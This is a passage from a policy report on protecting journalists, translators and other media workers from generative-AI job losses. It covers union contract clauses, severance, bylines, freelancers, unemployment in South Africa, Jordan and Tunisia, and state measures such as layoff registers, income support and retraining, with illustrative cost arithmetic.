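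The AP's terms don't appear to cover people who lose their jobs to generative AI, because the automation clause excludes the technology. The reasoning is presumably that the contract forbids job losses from generative AI, so nobody will need retraining. But if someone loses a job to it anyway and the union can't prove the cause, that person gets neither job protection nor retraining.

Retraining only works if the employer has vacancies. A newsroom that goes from four proofreaders to one has no proofreading job to offer the other three, and it may not be hiring reporters either. Training people while they still have their jobs depends less on vacancies. The union contract at the magazine publisher Future offers training in AI tools to employees who request it, according to Digiday.

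### Severance

Politico's ordinary severance is two weeks' pay per year of service, with a minimum of 8 weeks (10 after three years) and a maximum of 48. Employees it lays off because of AI get another ten weeks' pay, health insurance for the whole severance period, and preference for rehiring for nine months instead of four.

| Years of service | Ordinary severance | Severance after an AI-caused layoff |
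|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 10 | 20 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 24 or more | 48 weeks | 58 weeks |

The extra weeks help recent hires most, since they more than double the payment for someone with two years' service. They do little to discourage a layoff, because ten weeks' pay for a journalist on $78,000 a year costs $15,000, which the company recovers in ten weeks if software does the whole job.

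They also give Politico a financial reason to blame something other than AI. If it lays off 20 such people and cites falling revenue instead, it saves $300,000. The contract requires Politico to tell the union the reason for any layoff, so the union has a written statement to check against the evidence. Paying the higher rate for every layoff would remove the incentive, but few publishers would accept the cost.

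### Control of bylines

Politico's contract bars the company from using a journalist's byline "over their protest". Clauses like this are one of the few quick ways to resist an AI tool. At McClatchy, reporters in unionised newsrooms held a byline strike, demanding that the company keep their names off stories rewritten by an AI tool called the Content Scaling Agent. Managers in many newsrooms complied and put an editor's name on the stories instead.

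The labels on stories rewritten with AI came to depend on each newspaper's contract. At the Sacramento Bee, these stories named an editor and disclosed the use of AI. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, they carried the line "Reporting by" and the reporter's name. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told staff that the company would use reporters' names wherever their contracts allowed it.

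Withholding a byline does some harm to the publisher. McClatchy's Eric Nelson said reporters' names helped to show "authority" to Google. But the company can still use the reporting. Vetter said McClatchy owned the work and would rewrite it anyway, without credit. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman also feared that refusing would leave them behind in page views, which their managers track.

The dispute led all seven journalists at the Centre Daily Times to sign union cards within two weeks, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. Less than four months later, they ratified a contract with stronger AI protections, the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract* (2026) reported on 1 September. Nine days after that report, McClatchy laid off three of the paper's five news reporters.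 A clause that keeps reporters' names off AI stories does little for those who have lost their jobs.

### A share of licensing income

Publishers sell AI companies the right to use their archives, which their staff wrote, and US unions have made little headway in claiming a share. The New York Times Guild asked for one, but by late April 2026 management had rejected or altered most of the Guild's AI proposals, and the two sides still had no contract in September (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala Over AI*). Unions have bargained over resale income before, though. Politico's contract entitles staff to the proceeds of books, films and other new works based on their journalism, although that provision doesn't mention licensing to AI companies. The AP's contract has a side letter on stock photography revenue, according to the News Media Guild's *Summary of changes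 Editorial Unit* (2024).

In France, for example, the daily Le Monde licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024 and passes a quarter of the income on to its journalists. French journalists had an advantage because the law already entitled them to a fair share of what online platforms pay publishers for news.

Sharing licensing revenue gives each journalist a modest sum. If a publisher with 400 journalists earns $8 million a year from licensing, a 25% share gives each of them $5,000. That is about 6% of a $78,000 salary, so it can't make up for a lost job, and the payments may stop when the journalist leaves. Revenue sharing also gives staff a stake in deals that help chatbots answer readers' questions without sending them to the paper.

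### Why employers resist

Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told CJR that it is too soon to know where AI tools will end up, so the newsroom hesitates to make promises in a multiyear contract. The New York Times says it wants safeguards but needs flexibility as the technology changes. Publishers in financial trouble have a more urgent reason to want that flexibility. Kristine Sherred, who co-chairs the union unit at McClatchy's Tacoma paper, told The Stranger that she understands why struggling print papers want to use AI to keep up.

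How much a delay in layoffs costs an employer depends on the contract clause. Suppose a tool would let a publisher cut ten posts that each cost $78,000 a year. Sixty days' notice would cost the publisher about $128,000 in delayed savings. A 15-month ban on layoffs would cost up to $975,000, minus whatever the publisher saves when people leave voluntarily. A publisher close to bankruptcy might have to cut other jobs to cover that. Employers therefore have a serious argument against long bans on layoffs but a weak one against notice.

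Flexibility is also a poor argument against rules that the employer already claims to follow. The Times' own principles prohibit generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but management doesn't want that rule in the contract. An employer can rewrite its own principles at any time, unlike a contract. The AP's contract allows AI in news production only under employees' oversight and in line with "AP standards", and the company revised its AI standards in July 2026 (Associated Press' *AP updates newsroom standards for artificial intelligence* (2026)). A union that accepts such wording should ask to attach the current standards to the contract.

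Unions also dispute that AI will save the business. Schleuss argues that publishers should avoid something so unpopular and "focus on humans that are telling stories and holding power to account" (Tameez (2026), in *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). Few people in surveys are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, which supports this argument. But the popularity of the Content Scaling Agent's articles suggests that readers will click on such stories anyway.

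One compromise is to set a few firm rules and hold regular talks about everything else. ABC News must meet its union twice a year to discuss generative AI. After an eight-day strike, technology staff at the New York Times won a committee with similar meetings. Employers have also been willing to promise not to make digital replicas of their journalists, and they give up little by doing so.

Unions have the most leverage when a contract is about to expire or doesn't exist yet, because contracts such as Politico's ban strikes during their term. ProPublica's staff walked out for a day in April 2026, after more than two years of talks on a first contract (Poynter, 2026). Reuters journalists authorised a strike in November and reached a tentative deal on 7 December that included a 12% raise over three years and new AI guardrails (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract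 Touting 12% Wage Lift*).

Employers' positions also vary by country. Greece's federation of journalists' unions adopted a code of ethics on AI in 2025 and is now in talks with media owners. The federation's president says the owners agree with it so far (Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*). The main Italian journalists' union called two days of strikes because publishers refused basic rules on AI.

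Even a willing employer can only agree to terms on things it controls. Pearce (2026), in *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*, argues that media workers' greatest problem is their employers' weakness against much larger technology companies, more than their employers' power.

### Who is left out

These agreements usually don't cover freelancers. Politico's contract covers full-time and regular part-time editorial employees, and lets the company buy work from freelancers and subcontract work. A ban on AI layoffs may even hurt freelancers, because a publisher that can't cut staff can still cut its budget for freelance illustrations or translations.

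Freelancers often can't bargain collectively, because competition law treats each of them as a separate business. Staff illustrators can refuse through their union to work for less than a certain wage, but if 50 freelance illustrators agree not to accept less than $300 a drawing, US law may treat the agreement as price-fixing.

Some countries have made exceptions to competition law so that certain freelancers can bargain collectively. Germany allows collective agreements for freelancers who depend on one client. Journalists, writers and artists can qualify if a third of their income comes from that client. Ireland exempted freelance journalists, session musicians and voice-over actors in 2017. Under its 2022 guidelines, the European Commission accepts collective agreements for self-employed people without staff who earn at least half of their income from one client. It also says it won't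 act against those who bargain with a company that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million. A literary translator with six publishers could therefore join others in bargaining with a large one, though national courts don't have to follow the Commission's policy.

A staff union can help by negotiating over work as well as jobs, for instance with a clause that a magazine won't use generated images where it used to commission illustrators. The union has to be willing to use some of its bargaining power for people who may not be members.

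Newsrooms without a union have only the employer's policy to rely on. Nearly 90% of US workers have no union representation, according to Axios, and 13 McClatchy papers had none when the September layoffs happened. McClatchy took its public AI guidelines off the Miami Herald's website in April 2026, at the height of the dispute over its new tool, and needed nobody's consent. In the Philippines, company unions are few. A newsroom manager there who is also a director of the national journalists' union told the Reuters Institute that most newsrooms have only general rules on using AI responsibly, and that none of those rules includes a promise that AI won't replace journalists.

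## How high unemployment changes the problem

After a layoff, a journalist with no union agreement has to find another job. That may take a few hard months in a country where employers are hiring, but a layoff can end a career where a fifth or a third of the workforce is unemployed.

### How long the search lasts

If a jobseeker has the same chance of finding work every month, the average search lasts:

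average months = 1 ÷ monthly chance

Jobseekers with a 25% chance of finding work each month search for 4 months on average, while those with a 5% chance search for 20. After a year, 3% of the first group would still be looking, compared with 54% of the second.

Official statistics rarely include the monthly chance, but the unemployment rate gives a rough idea of it. If the number of jobs is steady:

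unemployment rate = chance of losing a job ÷ (chance of losing a job + chance of finding one)

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month, an unemployment rate of about 4% implies that an unemployed person has a 25% chance of finding work in a given month. A rate of about 17%, close to the current rates in Jordan and Tunisia, implies a 5% chance. South Africa's rate of 33.7% implies a chance of only 2% and an average search of more than four years. These estimates are crude because unemployment figures include many people who have never had a job, and an experienced reporter probably finds work sooner than a school leaver does.

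### Why the loss grows faster than the search

The next table adds unemployment insurance that pays 60% of a worker's old wage for up to six months. The amounts are averages over many workers who used to earn 1,000 a month, in any currency.

| | 25% monthly chance | 5% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average search | 4 months | 20 months |
| Wages lost | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Insurance received | about 1,970 | about 3,180 |
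| Loss after insurance | about 2,030 | about 16,820 |

The search is five times as long, but the loss after insurance is about eight times as large, because most of the longer search falls after the payments stop. Severance pay also covers a smaller share of a longer search. The extra ten weeks' pay that Politico owes after an AI-caused layoff would cover more than half of a 4-month search but only about a ninth of a 20-month one.

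Many workers get no unemployment insurance because schemes funded from payroll contributions generally pay nothing to people who worked without a formal contract, and often exclude freelancers too. In South Africa, about 12 million people worked in the formal sector in the third quarter of 2025, 4 million in the informal sector and 1.1 million in private households, according to TimesLIVE's *Unemployment falls to 31.9% in third quarter as 248,000 new jobs created* (2025). Three in ten workers were therefore outside the formal sector. People who lose formal jobs often fall back on informal work, but the informal sector lost 98,000 jobs in the third quarter of 2026 while formal employment grew by 268,000, according to Xinhua's *South Africa's unemployment rate edges up to 33.7 pct in Q3 2026* (2026).

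Long job searches also tend to get harder as they go on. A designer who has been out of work for a year has missed a year of new tools, and employers may wonder why nobody else has hired them. If the chance of finding a job each month starts at 5% and drops to 3% after the first year, the average search grows from 20 months to 27.

High unemployment also weakens the promise to cut jobs only through attrition, because people rarely resign when other jobs are scarce. If 15% of a newsroom's staff leave each year, the employer can shrink it by a fifth in about 16 months without dismissing anyone, but if only 5% leave, this takes more than four years. An employer that wants faster cuts will turn to layoffs, and one that keeps the promise will hire hardly any beginners for years.

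The country also gains less from the software. When a publisher replaces a proofreader with a program and the proofreader soon finds other work, the economy gets the proofreading plus their new work. If the proofreader is unemployed for 20 months, the publisher still saves money, but during that time the economy gets only the proofreading it already had. A labour ministry therefore can't use an employer's savings to measure the public benefit.

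### Exposure in richer and poorer countries

Poorer countries have fewer jobs that AI could do, according to *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study by the ILO and the World Bank published in March as ILO Working Paper 166. It applies the ILO's 2025 exposure index to 135 countries, which together have two-thirds of the world's workers. About 50 of these countries have detailed survey data on occupations. For the rest, the study uses employment totals for broader groups of occupations and the exposure scores of a country similar in features such as income, population and internet use.

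About 15% of jobs in low-income countries are exposed to generative AI, compared with about 32% in high-income countries. Most of the gap exists because the jobs most open to automation, such as clerical work, are rarer in low-income countries. The share of jobs that AI could help with differs less between the two. The paper's definitions put translators, journalists and proofreaders in the group at higher risk of automation, and graphic designers in the group that AI is more likely to assist.

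Gmyrek and colleagues then examined whether exposed workers had internet access. Surveys in 32 countries included a direct question about this. For the other countries in this part of the study, the researchers estimated each person's access from details such as age, education and occupation. Their model was right 83% of the time where they could check it.

People without internet access hold 66.9 million, or 15%, of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could assist. This share is far higher in the poorest countries. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3% of shop sales assistants are online, while nearly all of those in Poland are. But the few people in poor countries whose jobs are open to automation are mostly online already. Among university graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% have such jobs, and 72% of these graduates have internet access. Job losses could therefore come before productivity gains.

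This conclusion is probably right for media work, although internet access is an imperfect test of it. The surveys mostly measure whether people or their households are online, not whether their employers are. A newspaper can replace a proofreader who has no connection at home, and a foreign client can stop sending work to a translator regardless of the translator's connection. Almost every newsroom needs the internet to function, so a lack of access gives media workers little protection.

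The study also provides little evidence on the three countries discussed below. South Africa isn't among its 135 countries. Jordan and Tunisia are, but its data on internet access don't cover any country in the Middle East or North Africa.

Gmyrek and colleagues worry most that software could take over clerical work before poorer countries have created many clerical jobs. In today's rich countries, such jobs gave many women and young people a route into steady employment. That route may never open in poorer countries. Newsrooms could face a similar problem if the junior posts in which reporters and sub-editors learn the trade disappear.

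### The case that the scores are too high

The same paper contains evidence that standard exposure scores overstate the effect of AI in poorer countries. Skills surveys from 46 countries suggest that, even in highly exposed occupations, people in poorer countries do less of the analytical work that generative AI is best at and more manual and routine work. An index like the ILO's doesn't capture this difference because it assumes that an accountant in Ghana does the same tasks as an accountant in Japan.

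Gmyrek and colleagues therefore worked out how exposure across all 46 countries relates to four kinds of task: computer use, physical work, analysis and dealing with people. They then used this relationship to rescore each country based on the tasks its workers report. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

This correction probably matters less for media workers than for most others. It uses broad groups of occupations, and the international classification groups journalists and translators with lawyers and social workers, and designers with engineers. Much of the data for developing countries also comes from surveys between 2012 and 2016, when fewer people used computers at work. A sub-editor in Tunis corrects text on a screen all day, much as one in Paris does, so a lower average for the whole group is a poor reason to expect that job to be less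 exposed.

### Do low wages protect jobs?

Low wages give employers less reason to automate. Suppose a publisher pays $50,000 to connect an AI system to its archive and editing software, and then needs two fewer workers. If those workers each earned $78,000 a year, the system pays for itself in about four months. If they each earned $6,000, it takes more than four years, and by then the publisher will probably want a newer system.

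A publisher in a low-wage country can also more easily afford to keep staff to check every AI-drafted item. Reading a desk's 700 items takes 117 hours a week, which costs roughly $4,400 at the higher salary and $340 at the lower one.

The argument is much weaker for ordinary chatbots, because they need no large investment. A $20 monthly subscription is cheap compared with a monthly salary of either $500 or $6,500. Low wages should therefore slow the adoption of custom-built systems such as McClatchy's more than they slow a sub-editor's or a manager's use of ChatGPT.

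Low wages offer even less protection to people who sell their work abroad, because their main advantage was a low price. An American client who used to save money by hiring a designer in Dhaka can now save more by using an image generator. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research by Betai and Chen (2025) on a large online marketplace where most clients are in rich countries and many of the workers are in poorer ones. After ChatGPT's release, the number of service jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% on average, and the total value of the contracts fell by 48%. If the two averages are comparable, the average contract was worth about 15% less than before.

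### Freelancers in Bangladesh

For the study *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, published in November 2026, Syracuse University researcher Naim Bin Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Eleven of them worked in design and media, and nine in marketing and writing. Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI in their own work, 16 said that it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both.

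Of the 16 who expected replacement, 11 thought it would happen to somebody else, saying it threatened beginners, simple tasks or other lines of work. A web developer, for example, thought that AI was very bad for graphic design and content writing but that web work was still in high demand.

Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead of the people it replaces, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and clients pay less for it. One participant said freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but the rule had collapsed and people were charging $1 to $3. A designer whose price falls from $5 to $2 has to sell two and a half times as many logos to earn the same, and although AI makes it easy to draw that many, the designer still has to find the customers.

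A client can bring down a price without using AI. Another participant said that clients justified lower offers by saying they could also do the work with AI. In that kind of negotiation, the price depends on what the client believes about the software.

The study can't show how common any of this is. Hasan found the 30 participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, and 25 of them were students. Only three described pressure on prices directly, and the one who described the logo market first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then AI. No participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Still, 18 of the 30 supported their families fully or in part, so a fall in prices would hurt their relatives too.

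### South Africa, Jordan and Tunisia

Official figures put unemployment at 15% or more in all three countries:

| Country | Unemployment rate | Period | A second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 33.7% | July–September 2026 | about 42% including people who have given up looking |
| Jordan | 16.1% | April–June 2026 | 21% among Jordanian citizens |
| Tunisia | 15.0% | July–September 2026 | 37.2% among young people |

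South Africa's national statistics office counted 8.6 million unemployed people and another 3.7 million discouraged jobseekers, who want work but have stopped looking, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). Adding the discouraged jobseekers to both the unemployed and the labour force gives the 42% rate. This rate would still include a reporter who gave up looking for work after two years, while the official rate would not.

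South Africa's news industry was shrinking well before ChatGPT. Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand estimated in 2018 that the number of journalists had roughly halved in a decade, to about 5,000. The public broadcaster, SABC, shed 621 staff in 2021. In 2024 the publisher Media24 blamed the decline of print when it announced plans to close the print editions of several newspapers, including the Afrikaans daily Beeld, with hundreds of jobs at risk. No employer, union or researcher seems to have traced a South African media job cut to AI.

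Jordan's overall unemployment rate was 16.1% in the second quarter, according to Arab News' *Jordan unemployment falls to 16.1% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers everyone living in the country, including foreign workers, many of whom came to Jordan for a job. The rate among Jordanians was 21%, according to Tamimi's Arabic-language report on the same official statistics, *انخفاض البطالة بين الأردنيين 0.3 نقطة مئوية ليصل إلى 21%* (2026). The higher figure is more relevant to a Jordanian journalist.

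Jordan seems to have no recent public count of media jobs, but its newspapers have been in financial trouble for years. The state's social security fund is the largest shareholder in the daily Al-Rai, so a decision to cut staff there is partly political. The best evidence on AI in a Jordanian newsroom comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Newsrooms* (Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and Abdul Hamid, 2025), which is based on interviews with 14 journalists at the public broadcaster Al-Mamlaka TV. The interviews revealed four obstacles to using AI: too little training, language problems, a lack of trust in the results, and the small number of tasks the tools could do.

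These obstacles suggest that AI had not yet replaced many people at Al-Mamlaka, though the study covered how journalists used the tools, not how many jobs were lost. The language problem has probably eased since then, because AI has become much better at Arabic.

Tunisia's unemployment rate of 15% comes from the national statistics institute, INS, as reported in Selmi's *Chômage en Tunisie* (2026). Among university graduates, who include most journalists and translators, the rate was 22.5% at the end of 2025, compared with 15.2% overall, according to Financial Afrik's *Recul du chômage en Tunisie* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, unemployment was 21.6% among women and 11.8% among men, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). A female translator laid off in Tunis is therefore likely to have more difficulty finding new work than a male colleague.

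The overall unemployment rate can also fall while jobs disappear. Tunisia's rate fell from 15% to 14.9% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the number of unemployed fell by 19,300. But the labour force shrank by about 77,500 people, according to INS's *Indicateurs de l'emploi et du chômage au deuxième trimestre 2026* (2026), so about 58,000 fewer people had jobs. Some of this drop may be seasonal. A ministry that wants to know whether laid-off media workers are finding jobs should look at the number of people employed as well as the unemployment rate.

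The Tunisian state is a major media employer. It owns the national broadcaster, the news agency TAP and the French-language daily La Presse, and after the 2011 revolution it took over shares in other outlets from the former president's family. Journalists also face up to five years in prison for spreading false news online under a 2022 decree. As in Jordan, there seems to be no recent public count of media jobs and no documented case of a media employer cutting staff because of AI.

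A lack of documented cases is weak evidence that AI has eliminated no jobs. Britain and the United States have trackers of announced layoffs, but none seems to cover Jordan or Tunisia. If a newspaper in Amman had stopped using its two freelance translators last year, probably nobody would have recorded it. There is too little evidence to estimate AI-related media job losses in any of the three countries, or to conclude that there were none.

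### What journalists in Turkey fear more

In some countries, AI may also threaten media jobs less than the economy or the government does. Journo's *Turkey*, an article on a Turkish site about journalism, quotes five journalists on whether they expect to lose their jobs to AI. Hikmet Adal, an editor at the news site bianet, was somewhat worried about AI but more afraid of polarisation in the media, political pressure and the economic crisis, which is already causing job losses. Merve Tur, an online editor at the newspaper Evrensel, also considered political and economic pressure the greater threat.

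Both already use AI, Adal for preliminary research and Tur for tasks including translation. Others among the five thought that editors were more at risk than field reporters. Ceren Bâlâ Teke, an editor at the news site T24, saw no concrete risk yet but expected more open discussion of it in four or five years.

Five interviews can't represent a country's journalists, and people who work under political pressure may have less attention to spare for AI. The article contrasts the interviewees' views with a 2025 survey by Pressat, a British press release service, in which more than 70% of UK journalists feared that AI would leave them unemployed within a few years. The findings are hard to compare because Pressat asked only about AI, while Adal and Tur weighed it against other dangers.

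These dangers can also combine. A publisher that loses advertising in an economic crisis has a stronger reason to replace sub-editors with a chatbot, and one that wants to get rid of a critical reporter can blame the dismissal on new technology. Where governments put pressure on the press, a union investigating a layoff should therefore check which tasks the software now does and also compare what the dismissed journalists had published with the work of those who stayed.

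## How to write a state framework

Many media workers in countries with high unemployment have no union to investigate a layoff or bargain over a new tool, so their protection depends largely on the government. A state framework is a government's combined rules, funding and institutions for managing AI's effect on jobs. No country with high unemployment seems to have one for media workers. A ministry writing one has to assemble it from measures that governments designed for recessions, factory closures and failing newspapers.

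### Who has proposed what

International bodies have proposed many measures for workers in general but very few for media workers. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which member states adopted but don't have to follow, asks governments to secure a "fair transition" for employees at risk. It suggests retraining, ways of keeping people in work in the meantime, and "safety net" programmes for those who can't retrain.

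UNESCO's later brief on the news industry, *AI and the future of journalism* (Schiffrin, 2024), mentions that employers had already cut or changed jobs for writers, editors and translators. But its key messages are about copyright, competition and making AI companies pay for the journalism they use. Those payments would go to publishers, who could spend them on staff or on software.

The ILO's most relevant rule is its Termination of Employment Convention of 1982, which requires employers who plan dismissals for economic or technological reasons to consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. South Africa, Jordan and Tunisia have not ratified it, though their own labour laws contain similar duties. The International Federation of Journalists, a global federation of journalists' unions, has called for training and for collective bargaining over AI, which are mostly demands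 on employers.

South Africa has gone furthest of the three countries, through competition law rather than labour law. Its Competition Commission finished a two-year inquiry into media and digital platforms in November 2025 and secured money from Google for publishers. *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix* (Markovitz, 2025) reports that the South African National Editors' Forum has also proposed a separate fund, Journalism Fund SA. Markovitz runs a media think tank that took part in the inquiry on the editors' side. As of late 2026, none of these proposals would guarantee any income to a dismissed proofreader.

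### Counting the lost jobs

A ministry needs to know how many jobs are being lost to AI. One way to find out is to ask employers, as New York State has done since March 2025. Employers that file a mass layoff notice there must say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none cited AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

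By November 2025, US employers had blamed AI for 54,694 of the roughly 1.17 million job cuts they had announced that year, just under 5%. At that rate, seven or eight of the 160 companies should have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because it applies a share of jobs to a number of companies, but it is still hard to believe that none did. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb blames the lack of guidance on what counts, and says that until it exists "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

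Even if employers answered honestly, New York's disclosure rules would miss most media job losses. The rules apply to employers with at least 50 staff, and to layoffs of at least 25 people or a third of a site's staff, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. A magazine with 60 staff that dismissed three of its four proofreaders would not have to file a notice, and neither would a publisher that stopped using freelance translators or left junior posts empty.

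Other American governments are copying the idea anyway. Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026. California's will take effect in 2027 and require the state to publish a quarterly summary of technological job losses. California's law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). A bill in the US Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI layoffs to the Department of Labor.

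A New York bill could help track jobs that go unfilled, because it would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and other practices (Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). The legislature passed the bill in June, and in August its sponsor was still urging the governor to sign it.

A register costs little, since employers fill in the form and a few officials can check it. The main objection is that it produces false numbers. A ministry can reduce that problem by asking for facts instead of causes, because an employer may honestly doubt that AI caused a layoff but will know when it bought a translation tool. The form can ask for the occupation of each person dismissed, the software that now does any of their tasks, the date it arrived, and whether anyone else has taken over the work.

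Jordan, Tunisia and South Africa could build on their existing dismissal rules. Employers in Jordan must notify the labour ministry before they dismiss people for economic or technical reasons, and employers in Tunisia must notify the labour inspectorate. South African employers must give the workers or their union written reasons. Each ministry could add those questions to the notices that employers already write. It would need a yearly survey or tax records to cover freelancers.

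### Notice and consultation

Notice lets people look for a new job while they still have the old one. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where many workers become entitled to longer notice when they turn 55. Researchers compared people dismissed just before and just after that birthday, and found that those with more notice ended up in better-paid jobs. The workers with more notice were also less productive during the extra weeks, which is a cost to the employer.

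Advance notice helps less where jobs are scarce. Someone with a 25% chance of finding work each month has a 44% chance of finding it during two months' notice. If the monthly chance is 5%, the two-month chance is about 10%. Notice is still cheap for the employer. For someone who earns 300 a month, two months' notice costs at most 600, and less if the person does useful work.

Consultation is more useful before the employer buys the software than before the dismissals, because by the time a publisher announces redundancies it has usually spent the money and reorganised the desk. A law could require any media employer above a modest size to give staff 60 days' notice before introducing a tool that takes over part of someone's job, as the stronger union contracts already do. Employers object that each extra duty makes staff more expensive to hire. This is a serious objection where publishers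 can easily switch to people without contracts, so the duty should cover regular freelancers too.

### Income support and short-time work

Income support helps people most when they face a long job search. Brazil provides useful evidence because, as in many poorer countries, many people there work informally. Its unemployment insurance pays people for a few months after they lose a formal job, and the government once extended it by two months in some cities. The economists François Gerard and Gustavo Gonzaga found that most recipients would have spent those months without a formal job anyway, so the extension did little to discourage formal work and most of its cost was the benefit itself.

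The same finding raises a different objection, that some recipients work informally while drawing the benefit. A ministry can't prevent this entirely, but it can let people keep part of any small earnings they declare, which suits media workers who take occasional freelance jobs. Monthly payments are also safer than a lump sum. Another Brazilian study found that workers with lump-sum severance raised their spending by 35% when they lost their jobs, although they faced a long-term loss of 14%.

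Short-time work keeps people employed on fewer hours while the state replaces part of the lost wage. Germany used it heavily in the 2009 recession, when the scheme covered about 1.5 million people at its peak. The OECD estimated that it saved more than 200,000 permanent jobs. It cost roughly €5 billion that year, or up to €25,000 per job saved. The usual objection is that firms collect money for jobs they would have kept anyway. French research on the same recession found that the subsidy saved jobs in the worst-hit firms and was largely a windfall for the others.

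Short-time work needn't cost the state more than unemployment benefit. Suppose each person on the same desk of 40, whose work AI cuts by 30%, earns 300 a month. If the employer dismisses 12 of them and the state pays each 60% of the old wage, those 12 lose 40% of their income and the state pays 12 × 180 = 2,160 a month. If all 40 stay on 70% of their hours, each loses 90 in wages and the state replaces 54 of it. The state again pays 40 × 54 = 2,160, and each person loses 12% of their income.

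Hours return after a recession, but the software stays, so after a year the desk still needs only 28 people. If 15% of staff leave each year, 34 remain. If only 5% leave, as may happen when jobs are scarce, 38 remain, and the state must either pay for years or let ten people lose their jobs. Short-time work therefore makes sense for six months or a year, while a publisher reorganises and people retrain, but it can't be the main tool.

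### What income support would cost

The figures here are illustrative. Take a country with 4,000 media staff who earn an average of 300 a month, in any currency, and suppose that AI displaces a quarter of them in one year. The state pays 60% of the old wage for 12 months:

4,000 × 0.25 × 300 × 0.6 × 12 = 2.16 million

That is the maximum for staff, because it assumes nobody finds work within the year. The example also includes 2,000 freelancers who earn an average of 200 a month. We assume that a quarter of them lose all their work, another half lose half of it, and the state replaces 60% of what they lose.

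| What the scheme covers | Cost over 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1,000 staff, none of whom finds work | 2.16 million |
| 1,000 staff, 5% of those still looking find work each month | 1.65 million |
| 1,000 staff, 25% of those still looking find work each month | 0.70 million |
| 1,000 staff, none of whom finds work, plus 500 freelancers who lose everything | 2.88 million |
| The same, plus 1,000 freelancers who lose half their income | 3.60 million |

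How long people stay unemployed matters as much to the budget as how many people are covered. A ministry that copies its estimate of that time from a country where people find work quickly could budget less than half of what it needs.

Covering freelancers raises the maximum by a third if the scheme pays only those who lose everything, and by two thirds if it also pays for partial losses. Paying for partial losses suits freelance work better, since freelancers usually lose clients one at a time. It also requires a different test, because no employer issues a dismissal letter. Italy's ISCRO allowance is one model. Many self-employed people can claim it for six months if their income falls below 70% of its average over the previous two years, and they pay for it through a small extra contribution.

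A freelancer can manipulate an income test by sending December's invoices in January to make a bad year look worse. Averaging income over two years limits the gain. The test also doesn't distinguish an illustrator who lost clients to an image generator from one who took a long holiday, but the contributions pay for both, as they do in any insurance.

### Retraining

Retraining is popular, but its record is mixed. For *AI and the Future of Work* (De Leon, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), students at Columbia University surveyed more than 80 US workers in health care, media, entertainment and education. The sample isn't representative, but 53% wanted retraining, second only to the 60% who wanted legal protection against AI layoffs.

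The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, is the longest test of retraining for people displaced by economic change. It paid for training and extended benefits for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. The research firm Mathematica evaluated the programme for the Labor Department and found that participants earned less over four years than similar people who had not taken part. It estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

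The economist Benjamin Hyman later found a much better result. He compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones, which is close to a lottery. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. This method is more convincing because people who choose retraining may have had worse prospects to begin with.

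Neither result transfers easily to a country with few vacancies. If 100 people compete for 80 jobs, training changes who gets them but leaves 20 people without one. In Jordan, researchers randomly offered 45 hours of training in communication and other workplace skills to young women leaving community colleges, and found no effect on their employment. A ministry should therefore pay mainly for courses tied to an employer's vacancy. But media workers can sell their work abroad, so a course that moves a translator into medical texts may help even when there is no local work.

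### Hiring subsidies

The Jordanian experiment also tested subsidies. It gave some of the graduates a voucher that paid their employer 150 dinars a month, the minimum wage at the time, for up to six months. Each voucher was worth at most 900 dinars, or about $1,270. Employment rose by nearly 40 percentage points while the vouchers lasted. Four months after they expired, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

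A hiring subsidy can pay for a beginner to spend six months in a newsroom, but it probably won't create a lasting job. It may still be worth the money if AI has taken over the simple tasks that reporters and sub-editors used to learn on. In that case, the ministry should judge the scheme by what trainees can do afterwards and make sure employers don't use them to replace paid staff.

Subsidies for existing jobs are harder to target. New York gives local news outlets $30 million a year in payroll tax credits, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The credit is worth up to $25,000 a year per journalist, so the money covers 1,200 jobs at the full rate. If publishers would have kept half of those jobs without the credit, each job saved costs $50,000 a year, and if they would have kept nine in ten, it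 costs $250,000. There seems to be no published estimate of the actual share.

### A fund that platforms pay for

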